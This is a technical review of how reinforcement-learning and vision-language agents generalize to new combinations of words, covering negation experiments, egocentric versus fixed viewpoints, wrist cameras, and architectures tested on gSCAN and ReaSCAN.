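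The placing experiment is harder to pass while ignoring the words. The room contained a bed, a tray and three smaller objects, and an instruction might be "put a pencil on the bed". The agent learned to lift all the small objects but to place only some of them. The list of placed objects has 20 entries, though "candle" and "glass" each appear twice, so there may have been only 18. Another ten, including a teddy, a plate and a toilet roll, appeared only in lifting instructions during training. When told to put these ten on the bed or the tray, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

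To do this, the agent had to combine things it had learned separately. It had learned from the lifting episodes what a teddy looks like and how to pick one up, and from placing other objects how to find the bed or the tray, carry an object over it without hitting the headboard, and let go gently. The instruction also named one of two surfaces. If putting the right object on the wrong surface counted as a failure, an agent that used only the object's name would succeed half the time, and one that used only the surface's name would succeed a third of the time. An agent would therefore have to use both nouns to score above 90%.

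Hill and colleagues point out that the physical skill was not very demanding. Control in the simulator is much simpler than in the real world, and how the agent lifts an object depends on its size but hardly at all on its shape. A real gripper has to hold a mug and a pair of scissors differently, but in the simulator the same gripping action works for both, so a lifting routine learned on mugs needs almost no adjustment for helicopters. Placing depends more on shape, because a held object can catch on an obstacle and fall. The agent has only a single image from which to judge depth, so the simulator also draws a white box around any object within reach and a vertical line below a held object.

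### "Find a not x"

In the negation experiment, the room again contained two different objects. Some instructions named the target, as in "find a box". Others, such as "find a not box", required the agent to go to the other object. The agent learned to find every object by name but practised "not" with only some of them. Hill and colleagues varied the number of objects used to practise "not", and always tested it with the same eight others: a tennis ball, a toilet roll, a teddy, a rubber duck, a cube block, a cushion, a grinder and a racket.

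| Objects used with "not" in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with "not" and the eight held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent that had practised "not" with six objects scored 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When told to find something that was not a racket, it went to the racket more often than to the other object, so running out of time does not explain the low score. An agent would get the same score if it ignored "not" in a fifth of the trials, scoring 0% on those, and guessed in the rest.

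Hill and colleagues suspect that this agent had learned each negated phrase as a list of correct objects. The six objects were a basketball, a book, a bottle, a candle, a comb and a cuboid block. From the instruction "find a not book", the agent could have learned to avoid the book, but it could equally have learned "not book" as a name for the other five objects and gone to whichever of them it saw. If the other object in these episodes always came from the same six, both rules would earn the full reward. An agent using lists would have to learn only 6 × 5 = 30 combinations of a phrase and a correct object.

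The two rules give different results when the phrase is new. An agent that avoids the named object can handle "not racket" as soon as it has learned what a racket is. An agent that relies on lists has no list for "not racket". The missing list alone would make it choose at random and score 50%. The score probably fell below 50% because the agent had learned the word "racket" from instructions to find one, and could use only that part of the phrase.

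The lists grow from 40 × 39 = 1,560 combinations to learn with 40 objects to 9,900 with 100, while the rule of avoiding the named object stays the same. This could explain why the test score rose even though the training task became harder for the agent. Still, 78% is far from mastery, since an agent would get this score by applying "not" correctly in 56% of trials and guessing in the rest.

### Whether the number of objects is the cause

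Hill and colleagues take these results as evidence that an agent's grasp of an abstract word depends strongly on the size of its training set. The trend is large, but other things changed along with the number of negated objects, and the results do not show which change mattered. The agent also learned to find the eight test objects, so its vocabulary of objects grew from 14 to 48 to 108, and the share it had practised with "not" rose from 43% to 93%. The kinds of objects changed too. The set of 40 consisted of small household goods and toys, while most of the set of 100 were of other kinds, including sofas, wardrobes, printers and refrigerators.

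Hill and colleagues do not describe how they chose the second object in each test episode, and this choice could also have affected the trend. If they drew it from all the objects the agent knew, then in the 100-object condition it would usually have been one of the trained objects. These had often been the right answer to a "not" instruction, whereas the eight test objects might never have been. An agent that merely favoured the trained objects would have scored well without understanding "not". Drawing both objects from the held-out set, as Hermann and colleagues did for colours and shapes, would prevent this.

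In the placing task, agents that practised with about 20 objects succeeded with new ones more than 90% of the time, while agents in a reduced version with three practised objects succeeded 63% of the time. This fits the idea that practising a verb on more objects helps an agent apply it to new ones. But the reduced version also had only one surface and a third as many objects overall, so the evidence is only suggestive.

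*Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) provides stronger evidence for the list explanation. Its agents moved around a grid and followed instructions that showed a picture of an object, sometimes followed by a symbol meaning "something different from this". The agents had the same type of image network as those of Hill and colleagues. They trained with 20 objects and were then tested on new ones, in maps that contained one rewarded object and one penalized object. The instruction pointed to the rewarded object in some tests and to the penalized one in others. An agent that follows instructions should collect much more reward in the first case. The table gives the agents' reward as a multiple of the reward collected by an agent moving at random.

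| Instruction and training | Instruction points to the rewarded object | Instruction points to the penalized object |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not", trained until learning levelled off | 3.08 | 1.34 |
| Without "not", stopped early | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| With "not", trained until learning levelled off | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| With "not", stopped early | 3.09 | 1.26 |

To decide when to stop training early, León and colleagues regularly tested the agent on six further objects and kept the version that did best. Stopping early made little difference to instructions without "not", but the agent followed instructions with "not" only when training was stopped early. Agents trained for longer did slightly better when the instruction pointed to the wrong object, but the difference was within the spread between runs. León and colleagues conclude that an agent trained for too long treats "not copper" as a single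 word for all the other training objects, as Hill and colleagues had suspected.

Factors other than the number of objects therefore matter too. With the same 20 objects, whether an agent followed "not" depended on when training stopped, and with some network designs six objects were enough. A larger set probably helps by making the lists harder to learn, so training is less likely to end with an agent that relies on them. León and colleagues' agents did not need to know any names, however, because the instruction itself showed the object.

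### Negation in later models

Many later networks still handle negation poorly, even though they have learned from far more words and images than any of these agents. Networks that match images with captions, such as CLIP, are the weakest. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such networks could choose the right description of an image from four options. Most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description stated what was in the image, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was missing. Versions with up to seven times as many parameters were no better.

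CLIP scored below chance for much the same reason as the agent that went to the racket. For a photograph of a dog, the right answer might be "This image does not include a cat". The networks tended to choose "This image does not include a dog", because it mentions the animal in the picture. They represented "a dog" and "no dog" almost identically. In *HANCLIP* (2026), three networks of this type still averaged 26% to 35% on the same kind of question. A method for improving their handling of negation raised this to 36% to 41%.

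Models that answer questions about images do better. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) tested 20 of them on questions with two possible answers, such as "Who did not write this book?" The best, Qwen2-VL-72B, answered 92.2% of the ordinary questions correctly and 72.7% of the negated ones. It must have used the word "not" most of the time, because ignoring it would have produced a score of about 8% on the negated questions. Across the 20 models, accuracy was an average of 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions. People answered 89% of a sample of the negated questions correctly, and most of their errors were due to a lack of specialist knowledge.

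Zhang and colleagues also found signs that performance on negated questions first falls and then rises as models get larger. Small models often answer as if "not" were absent. As models get better at the original question, this mistake more reliably produces the wrong answer to the negated one, until the models are large enough to take "not" into account. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training contains too few examples of negation, since "not" occurs in only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune one typical model. A model may therefore have learned thousands of nouns from training data in which few of them are negated.

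These models are now old, but Yoon, Lim and colleagues found the same weakness in newer ones in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026). They added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, for example "What is not the capital of Spain?" Across eight models, the answer stayed the same in 37% to 71% of cases. On questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in about 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 30%, though neither is its maker's strongest model. Some of the questions are so odd that a person might think the "not" was a mistake, which may explain part of the failure.

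Yoon and colleagues also examined how the open models among these change their answer, when they do. The models weaken the original answer and strengthen a default alternative of the right type, such as Paris for capitals. They do not seem to work out the original answer and then exclude it. This method fails when the original answer is very strong or is itself the default.

Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions made one model rely even more on its favourite answers. It changed its answer in 97% of cases, up from 58%, but mostly to the same few alternatives. When the original answer was the favourite, the model changed it in only 19% of cases, down from 34%. As with the agent that practised "not" on six objects, training had rewarded a rule that works for only some negated examples. A training method that demanded a larger correction when the model was more confident of its original answer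 largely avoided this. It raised the rate of changed answers from 47% to 85% on five sets of questions not used in training.

Robots can have the same problem. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models, trained by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, on instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". When none of the training instructions contained negation, the models almost always failed at negated ones.

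| Policy | Ordinary instructions, trained without negation | Negated instructions, trained without negation | Negated instructions, trained with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.1% | 1.1% | 68.9% |
| π0 | 68.2% | 15.4% | 71.3% |
| π0.5 | 92.8% | 2.6% | 88.6% |

The robots could do the tasks, and their scores on negated instructions were too close to zero to be the result of guessing. They tended to act on the object they were told to leave out. On a real robot arm, π0.5 carried out 91.6% of ordinary instructions but 12.4% of negated ones. In simulation, its success rate rose only to 55.7% when a separate vision-language model rewrote each negated instruction as an ordinary one.

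Li and colleagues then showed that π0.5 could learn to obey negated instructions without new demonstrations. They added a small set of layers and trained them to make the policy process the image as it would for an ordinary instruction with an acceptable outcome. For "any food except the chips", that could be the instruction to place the hamburger on the plate. Success on negated instructions rose to 88.5% in simulation and 88.8% on the real arm. But they aimed to adapt the policy to a given set of negated instructions, so these scores do not show whether it could apply "except" to an object it had never practised the word with, which Hill and colleagues tested with their agent.

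## How viewpoint and variety of views affect generalization

Hill and colleagues compared how well agents handle new combinations of words when they learn from images of a grid world or a 3D room. They used matching tasks in both settings, with the same network design and five training runs per condition. They then altered the grid agent's view to find out which difference between the settings mattered.

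### The same tasks in a grid and in a 3D room

In the colour-and-shape task, agents in the 3D room averaged 97% on the held-out pairs, and those in the grid averaged 91%. The grid version had the same number of colours and shapes, but the shapes were different. Both scores are well above the 75% that a one-word rule would get with evenly mixed distractors. The six-point gap could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would turn up in about one comparison in five if the setting made no difference (p = 0.20).

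The second comparison used the reduced placing task, which had ten objects and a bed. During training, the agents lifted all ten objects but put only three of them on the bed. The test was to put the other seven there.

In the grid version, the agent had a fixed overhead view of a nine-by-nine room. It could move one square up, down, left or right, and had 40 steps. It picked up an object by walking onto its square, and the object then covered the agent in the image. The episode ended when the agent walked onto the bed with an object, and it received a reward if the object was the one named.

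Agents in both settings succeeded 99% of the time in training. With the seven new objects, the agents in the 3D room succeeded 63% of the time and those in the grid 40%. When the grid agents failed, they put the wrong object on the bed or hesitated until time ran out. If each room held three small objects, as in the full version of the task, taking one at random to the bed would succeed 33% of the time, so the grid agents did little better than chance.

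This comparison does not isolate the effect of viewpoint, because the 3D room also had simulated physics, 26 actions instead of four, and everyday objects instead of flat symbols.

### An overhead view that moves with the agent

Hill and colleagues therefore kept the grid and changed only what the agent saw. They replaced the view of the whole grid with a five-by-five-square window that stayed centred on the agent. This view is egocentric, although it is still from above and does not turn with the agent. The training task was harder for the agents, but their success rate with new objects rose from 40% to 60%.

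The small window also hid most of the room. An agent in one corner had to remember where a bed in the opposite corner was, and this practice might have made its behaviour more robust. To test this, Hill and colleagues trained agents with a centred window twice as large as the room, so that everything was always in view. These agents succeeded 64% of the time, so hiding part of the room did not cause the improvement. The larger window required a slightly lower image resolution. Hill and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed view of the same size and resolution, but they do not report those agents' scores.

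Another possible cause was that a carried object hides the agent. With a fixed view, the agent then has to remember which object in the image it is under, whereas with a centred view it is always in the middle. Hill and colleagues put a white background behind the carried object to show where the agent was, but this did not help.

| View in the placing task | Success in training | Success with new objects, mean and standard deviation |
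|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view of the whole room | 99% | 40% ± 14 |
| Grid, fixed view, agent visible behind its load | not reported | 38% ± 7 |
| Grid, centred window of five by five squares | 93% | 60% ± 14 |
| Grid, centred window showing the whole room | not reported | 64% ± 4 |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% ± 6 |

The result for the visible agent is harder to interpret than the result for the large window, because showing the agent also changed how a carried object looked. The agents had practised carrying only three objects to the bed, and Hill and colleagues suggest that three may be too few for a network to learn to tell the agent apart from the object it carries. The network may therefore have been unable to use what the image showed about the agent's position.

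They attribute the benefit of the centred view to its "invariant frame of reference", in which the agent stays at the same place in the image. This could help in the grid because, with a fixed view, the right move depends on both the agent's square and the bed's square, which can be arranged in 81 × 80 = 6,480 ways. The agent also has to recognize its own position from an image in which the object it carries covers it. If it has learned to do this only while carrying a circle, a square or a triangle, it may fail when carrying a plus sign.

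With a centred view, the right move depends only on where the bed is relative to the middle of the image. There are 17 × 17 − 1 = 288 such positions, and the right move for each is the same whatever the agent is carrying. An agent that has learned to move up when the bed is above the middle can do so with any object. Hill and colleagues did not examine the networks to see whether they work this way, and acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why their agents generalize.

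In the first version of the paper, they attributed the generalization to the invariances of "a first-person, egocentric perspective", but the abstract of the final version, *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent*, refers to "visual invariances". The later wording fits the grid results better, because the centred window improved generalization though it was not a first-person view.

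The centred view may have improved results on the placing test entirely by helping the agents control their movements, rather than by improving their understanding of words. The agents had already learned the names of all ten objects from the lifting instructions, and an agent could understand which object to move and still fail because it lost track of its own position. In the colour-and-shape task, where the agent only has to walk to the right object, the choice of view made a much smaller difference.

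### How strong the statistical evidence is

Hill and colleagues report t(8) = 3.48 and p < 0.005 for the comparison between the fixed grid view and the 3D room. The t value is the difference between the two averages divided by its estimated standard error, and the 8 reflects the ten training runs. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, gives p = 0.008 for this t value. Only a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the expected direction, gives a p value below 0.005. However, their p = 0.20 for the colour-and-shape task is the two-tailed value for its t of 1.38. They do not state which test they used. The inconsistency does not change the conclusion, since p = 0.008 is still strong evidence of a difference.

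The evidence is weaker for the comparison that isolates viewpoint, which is between the fixed view and the five-by-five window. The reported t(8) = 2.35 gives a two-tailed p of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the average for the fixed view is 40% in the main text but 42% in the appendix, and recalculating from the rounded averages with 42% gives a p of about 0.08.

Both centred views scored at least 60%, while both fixed views scored about 40%. This agreement between conditions is more convincing than any single test. Comparing the large centred window with the original fixed view gives a p-value of about 0.006, but the two images also differed in size and resolution.

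### Changes of viewpoint in games

Other researchers have tested similar changes of view in video games, without any instructions in words. Their results therefore concern control only.

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained agents on simple 2D games seen from above. They centred the image on the player, cropped it to the player's surroundings, or rotated it so the player always faced up. They trained three agents for each combination of these changes and tested them on new levels. The table gives the share of new levels won.

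| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulder Dash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 49% |
| Centred | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 86% |
| Centred and cropped | 15% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Rotated | 71% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Centred and rotated | 49% | 0.9% | 0% | 55% |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 63% | 22% | 1.0% | 86% |

Centring alone is the change closest to Hill and colleagues' large window, and it made a big difference only in Solarfox. In that game a spaceship must collect diamonds while avoiding bullets and the edges of the map, so success depends on where things are relative to the ship.

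In Simple Zelda, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door. Both were always to the player's left in training and to the right in the test. Agents with a fixed view learned to go left. Centring the image did not prevent this, because it does not change directions in the image, but rotating it did. This suggests that a change of view helps only with the kind of variation it removes, which is variation in the player's location for centring and in its heading for rotation.

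Agents could still exploit small cues that remained in the new view. In early experiments with rotated views, the agents worked out which way was left from the pixels of the rotated player figure, so Ye and colleagues had to replace the figure with a plain square.

The more recent *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) replaced images with a list of objects and their types, positions and velocities. Such positions are usually measured from a corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues instead measured positions and velocities relative to the player, so an object's position p became p − p_player. Across 13 Atari games, this raised the typical score of a transformer agent from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level, and that of a simpler network from 0.62 to 0.77. When the researchers altered the games after training, the transformer lost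 30% of its score with screen positions but only 4% with positions relative to the player.

They also tested whether it matters which object the positions are measured from. In the game Tag, the player has to catch a moving target among distractors. The coordinates in this game also turned with the chosen object's heading.

| Positions measured from | Catches in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| The player | 22.4 |
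| The target | 20.7 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 |
| A fixed origin (ordinary coordinates) | 1.8 |

Measuring from a landmark also makes positions relative and protects the agent if the whole scene shifts. It did not help in Tag, because the player and target both still moved around in the agent's input. This supports the explanation based on an object keeping a constant place in the image, though that object can be the target instead of the agent. However, the agents with ordinary coordinates barely learned Tag, whereas Hill and colleagues' agents with a fixed view mastered their training task and failed only with new objects. The Tag results are therefore mainly evidence about how easily an agent learns a task, and weaker evidence about generalization.

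### Cameras on robot hands

On a robot arm, a camera mounted on the hand gives the closest equivalent of an egocentric view. If the hand and a cube both move ten centimetres to the left, the hand camera's view of the cube stays the same, while a fixed camera's view changes.

*Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared the two cameras on a task in which a robot had to pick up an object after the table's height, its texture or the surrounding distractors had changed. In simulation, agents trained by reinforcement learning averaged 95% success in these new conditions with the hand camera and 47% with the fixed camera. A real robot trained from 360 demonstrations succeeded 85% of the time in familiar conditions with either camera. In new conditions, it succeeded 52% of the time with the hand camera and 20% with the fixed camera. The kind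 of object never changed, and the robots received no instructions in words.

The hand camera's narrow view can also hurt performance. In two further simulated tasks, the goal or the object to pick up started out of its view, and agents with only this camera learned and generalized worse than those with the fixed camera. Adding the fixed camera solved this problem but worsened generalization in some other tasks, where the hand camera already showed enough. Hsu and colleagues got the best results by using both cameras while limiting how much information the network could take from the fixed one. Across six tasks, average success in new conditions was 84% with this method, compared with 70% for the hand camera alone and 67% for both cameras without the limit.

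A wrist camera can also make a policy look more adaptable than it is. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, studied robot policies that predict future images as well as movements. These policies receive written instructions, but the tests changed only the position of the scene camera. Success fell from 98.5% to 79.5% for a policy that also had a wrist camera, and from 93.2% to 26.0% for one without.

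The wrist camera moves with the arm, so moving the scene camera barely changes the wrist camera's view. When Huang and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, the policy with a wrist camera still succeeded 67% of the time on these tests. The policy had mostly avoided the change of view instead of learning to handle it. *WARP-VLA* (2026) tested existing policies with the wrist camera's viewpoint changed, and their success rates dropped substantially.

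### Learning from one view or many

An agent in a 3D room also sees each object from many positions as it moves. To test whether this helps generalization, Hill and colleagues turned the colour-and-shape task into a classification problem. The classifier received the first image of an episode and the instruction, and predicted whether the named object was on the left or the right. The agent started from the same kind of image but had to walk to the object. The two networks differed only in the final layer and trained on the same instructions.

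| Learner | Training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with one still image | 95% | 80% ± 5 |
| Moving agent | 100% | 100% ± 0 |

The difference on the held-out pairs is far too large to be due to chance. With evenly mixed distractors, a classifier that used only the colour word could score 75%. The classifier's 95% on the training pairs rules out reliance on a single word for those pairs, but its 80% on new pairs is only slightly above 75%. If it always succeeded when colour was enough to identify the target, it was right in only 60% of the trials that depended on shape. Hill and colleagues do not report the two kinds of trial separately, so the classifier may instead have used both words unreliably.

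They suggest that the moving agent benefits from an implicit form of *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of an image without changing the right answer. For example, a programmer might shift or crop a picture of a red ball so that the network cannot rely on where the ball appears. The moving agent gets such variations by walking around. While it carries out "find a red ball", the ball grows larger, moves across the view and appears against different parts of the wall, but the instruction and the correct object stay the same. Features that keep changing, such as the ball's size in the image, are therefore poor guides to what "red ball" means, while its colour and shape remain useful. Ye and colleagues suggest that cropping the view around the player has a similar effect, because it shows the agent a wider range of situations.

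The experiment does not prove that variety in training caused the difference, because the agent also had advantages during the test. It could approach the objects, see them in more detail and change direction before touching one, while the classifier had to decide from a single distant image. Hill and colleagues suggest that distance may also explain the classifier's lower score in training. In addition, the agent learned from reward, while the classifier learned from correct answers. Training the classifier on images from the agent's walks and testing it on single images would show how much the variety itself contributes.

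Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training on varied views helps a policy cope with new ones. Their policy without a wrist camera succeeded only 21% of the time when the scene camera moved around the robot. They trained it further on pairs of images that showed the same moment from two cameras, using horizontal angles up to 62 degrees but omitting those between 20 and 30. The policy then succeeded 86% of the time at the omitted angles, but 64% of the time at angles beyond 62 degrees.

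Part of the reason may be that ordinary training on many views teaches the right action for each image separately, without directly requiring the policy to act the same way when two images show the same situation. Huang and colleagues added this requirement by penalizing the squared difference between the policy's outputs for the two images. They applied the penalty to movements but not to predicted images, which should differ between cameras. Success beyond 62 degrees rose from 64% to 76%, but the gap did not improve. Hill and colleagues' agent had no such penalty, so it benefited only from ordinary variety.

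Varying the viewpoint also helps only if the viewpoint does not reveal the task. In one of the few viewpoint experiments that involve words, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025, *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*) trained the vision-language-action model π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. It had learned to choose the action from the camera position instead of the instruction.

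Xing and colleagues also calculated how strongly view and task are linked in a data set made of two equally large parts that share no views and no tasks. Their measure runs from 0, where the view reveals nothing about the task, to 1, where each determines the other:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of views and tasks within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has one view and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each part has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, it contributes 2 bits for views and 2 bits for tasks, so C is 8 and the link falls to one third.

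Even then, any view is enough to tell which part of the data an example comes from, and so which four tasks are possible. The calculation assumes that view and task are unrelated within each part. If so, the link between view and task in the whole dataset disappears once both parts have the same mix of views or the same mix of tasks. Hill and colleagues' 3D room avoids much of this problem because the program places the objects at random in each episode, so the agent cannot learn to associate an instruction with a particular view of the room.

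## How the network's structure affects generalization

Hill and colleagues changed what their agents saw while keeping the network the same. Other researchers gave different networks the same instructions, scenes and training signal. Networks that did about equally well in training often performed very differently on new combinations of words, depending on how they combined words with images and how their image filters fitted the scene.

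### Instructions that select image features

The standard design concatenates the image features with the representation of the instruction, so the later layers have to learn which features matter for each phrase. In their Doom experiments, Chaplot and colleagues replaced concatenation with *gated attention*, in which the instruction strengthens some image features and suppresses others.

Their image network produces 64 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned feature is present at each place in the view. A further layer converts the instruction into 64 weights between 0 and 1, one per channel, and the program multiplies every number in a channel by that channel's weight:

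gated feature(i, x, y) = aᵢ × feature(i, x, y), where a = sigmoid(W · instruction + b)

Here, i is the channel, and x and y give the position in the view. W and b are learned numbers, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network has only two channels, one that responds to green and one that responds to pillars. The view contains a green torch, a red pillar and a green pillar. The table shows the total signal that remains at each object after gating.

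| Instruction | Weights for green and pillar | Green torch | Red pillar | Green pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green object" | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Pillar" | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Green pillar" | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that walks towards the strongest signal will find the green pillar even if no training instruction combined "green" and "pillar", provided the new phrase gives a high weight to the channels for both words. The design does not guarantee this, because the network computes the weights from a representation of the whole phrase. However, when Chaplot and colleagues inspected the weights, they found one channel that was active for pillars, another for armour and another for skull-shaped keys. Held-out instructions activated the channels that matched their words. The word "object", which applies to everything, had no channel of its own.

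The agents were trained on 55 instructions and tested on 15 held-out ones. In the easy setting, the five objects stood in a row in front of the agent. In the medium setting they were scattered but in view, and in the hard setting the agent might have to search for them.

| Setting | Training instructions, joined end to end | Training instructions, gated | Held-out instructions, joined end to end | Held-out instructions, gated |
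|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 80% | 81% |
| Medium | 80% | 89% | 54% | 75% |
| Hard | 24% | 83% | 12% | 73% |

The largest gap, in the hard setting, is weak evidence about generalization because the network that joined its inputs had hardly learned the task. It succeeded on only 24% of the training instructions, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five objects. In the easy setting, gating made no difference. The medium setting is the best evidence because both networks had learned the task, and the gated one lost 14 points on held-out instructions while the other lost 26. In all six comparisons, gating also raised the held-out scores of agents that learned by imitating a perfect guide.

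Chaplot and colleagues chose the four wrong objects at random, so one word of the instruction was probably often enough to find the target. In the later Doom experiments with questions and instructions, a gated network could not follow instructions containing words that had appeared only in questions during training, but a network with one channel reserved for each word could.

### gSCAN, a wider set of tests

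Tests of gated attention mainly covered combinations of attributes and objects. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) covered more kinds of combination with gSCAN, a version of SCAN set in a grid world. A typical command is "walk to the small red circle cautiously". The grid is six squares by six, and its objects come in four colours, three shapes and four sizes. The network receives a list of each square's contents instead of an image.

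Networks learn gSCAN by imitation, not from reward. The training set contains about 368,000 demonstrations, each pairing a command and a grid with the correct actions. A network passes a test item only if it gets every action right. Ruis and colleagues considered a version with reward but thought it was unlikely to help networks identify the target. Results on the benchmark therefore show what different network structures can learn from a more informative signal than reward.

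Several of the tests concern which object the command refers to. Yellow squares are often the target in training, but the command never calls them yellow. Red squares appear in training only as background objects, never as the target. The network also learns in training to go to circles of size 2 when the command says "the circle" or "the big circle". In the test of relative size, such a circle is the smallest in the grid and the command calls it "small".

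Another test concerns weight. Objects of sizes 3 and 4 are heavy and need two pushes or pulls to move one grid cell. The network has to push a square of size 3, though it has only pulled squares of that size in training.

The other tests require new sequences of actions. In training, the target is never south-west of the agent, "cautiously" (looking both ways before each step) appears in only one demonstration, and "while spinning" appears with other verbs but never with "pull".

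The table compares the baseline of Ruis and colleagues with two later systems, both transformers. The first is from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). The second receives automatically generated examples and is from *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023).

| Test | Baseline | Transformer | Transformer with generated examples |
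|---|---|---|---|
| No new combination | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Yellow squares called "yellow" | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Red squares as the target | 24% | 99% | 98% |
| Circles of size 2 called "small" | 35% | 99% | 99% |
| Pushing squares of size 3 | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Target to the south-west | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| "Cautiously" after one demonstration | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% | 80% |

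The baseline combines a convolutional network for the grid with LSTMs for the command and the actions. It handled heavy squares well but did badly on nearly everything else. It averaged 55% on yellow squares, with a standard deviation of 39 points across three runs, so the same design did well in some runs and poorly in others. On the relative size test, it succeeded 53% of the time when the command also gave the colour. A network that ignores "small" would be right half the time, because the program always places two objects of different sizes with the named colour and shape.

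Longer action sequences were tested using a separate training set, which had sequences of up to 15 actions. After training on it, the baseline got 19% of 16-action sequences right and under 1% of those with 18 or more actions.

### Attention between words and grid squares

Qiu and colleagues' transformer solved all the tests of identifying which object a command refers to. In a transformer, an attention mechanism lets each part of the input draw information from the parts most relevant to it. In earlier networks for gSCAN, attention let the words draw information from the grid. Qiu and colleagues added attention in the other direction, so that a square containing a red object can draw on the word "red".

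They then removed the attention between words and squares from the part of the network that reads the input. The score fell only from 100% to 97% on commands without new combinations, but it fell from 100% to 31% on yellow squares, from 99% to 32% on red squares, and from 99% to 43% on relative size. The two versions had the same training data and learned the familiar commands almost equally well, so the larger drops on new combinations are strong evidence that structure affects generalization.

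An extra training task can have some of the same effect. In *Think before you act*, Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020) used a network close to the baseline but also trained it to identify the target before moving. It scored 87% on yellow squares and 81% on red squares, but it did not solve the tests that need new action sequences.

Qiu and colleagues' transformer needed a lot of data to succeed. Its scores on most tests fell sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the demonstrations, or some 144,000 examples, even though the language has only three shapes and four colours.

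The same attention could also hurt generalization. Qiu and colleagues also tested commands such as "walk to a blue square north of a red circle". In two of these tests, the target's position relative to the other object was new. The full transformer scored 59% and 50%, while the version without attention between words and squares scored 86% and 87%. The full transformer was slightly better on familiar positions, so it had probably fitted the training positions too closely.

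Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, raised these two scores to 99.5% and 96.5%. They removed the convolutional filters, which mainly relate neighbouring squares, and gave the transformer each square separately with its row and column. They also let words exchange information with other words, and squares with other squares, before combining the words with the squares. In a simpler task, they found that a single attention layer was enough to identify objects with new combinations of attributes.

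### Failures that come from the data or the input

*ReaSCAN* (2021) extends gSCAN with commands that identify the target by its relation to other objects, for example a blue circle in the same row as a green square. Sikarwar and colleagues' network averaged 82% on its tests, compared with 70% for the earlier transformer. When they added the target's location to the command, the network scored 99.9% on every test, so nearly all its errors came from failing to find the target.

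Some of these errors came from the input encoding rather than the network. When an object stood in the corner of a box, the ReaSCAN program added the object's list of properties to the box's. A red box with a blue circle therefore had the same encoding as a blue box with a red circle. Storing the box's colour and size separately improved the network's results on the affected tests.

On another test, the network scored 27% because the training data did not determine the right answer. Training commands described an object "that is" in some relation to a second object "and" to a third. In the test, another "that is" replaced the "and", so the last relation applied to the second object instead of the first. No training command showed that the two connecting phrases differ in this way. Sikarwar and colleagues found that swapping them left the network's answer unchanged about 94% of the time. When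 they changed the training data to make the difference clear, their transformer could handle deeper chains of descriptions than those in its training data.

### New sequences of actions

In two of the tests it failed, Qiu and colleagues' transformer usually ended on the correct square (98% of the time with "cautiously" and 88% with "pull while spinning") but moved in the wrong manner. A reward for reaching the named object would have missed most of these failures. In the south-west test, it never ended on the correct square, although it reached the right row or column in most cases. Ruis and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their baseline, which attended to the correct square but usually walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn.

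The spinning test also measures generalization to longer action sequences. Its correct answers average 43 actions, compared with 14 in training, and a single mistake makes an answer wrong.

Spilsbury and colleagues improved the score on this test by giving the network examples. For each new command, one model writes similar commands for the same grid, such as "push the circle while spinning" and "pull the circle hesitantly". A second model, trained on the ordinary demonstrations, predicts the actions for each one. A third uses these examples to predict the actions for the new command. While training the third model, the researchers kept shuffling which symbol stood for which action, so that it had to find patterns in the examples instead of memorizing sequences. It scored 80% on the spinning test, but only 18% without the shuffling.

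This method helps only when the training data contains, in some form, the pattern a command requires. Spinning before each pull follows the same pattern as spinning before each push, which is common in training. But only 6% of the training data matches the pattern needed to go south-west, even after relabelling the actions, and only 0.0001% matches the pattern for "cautiously".

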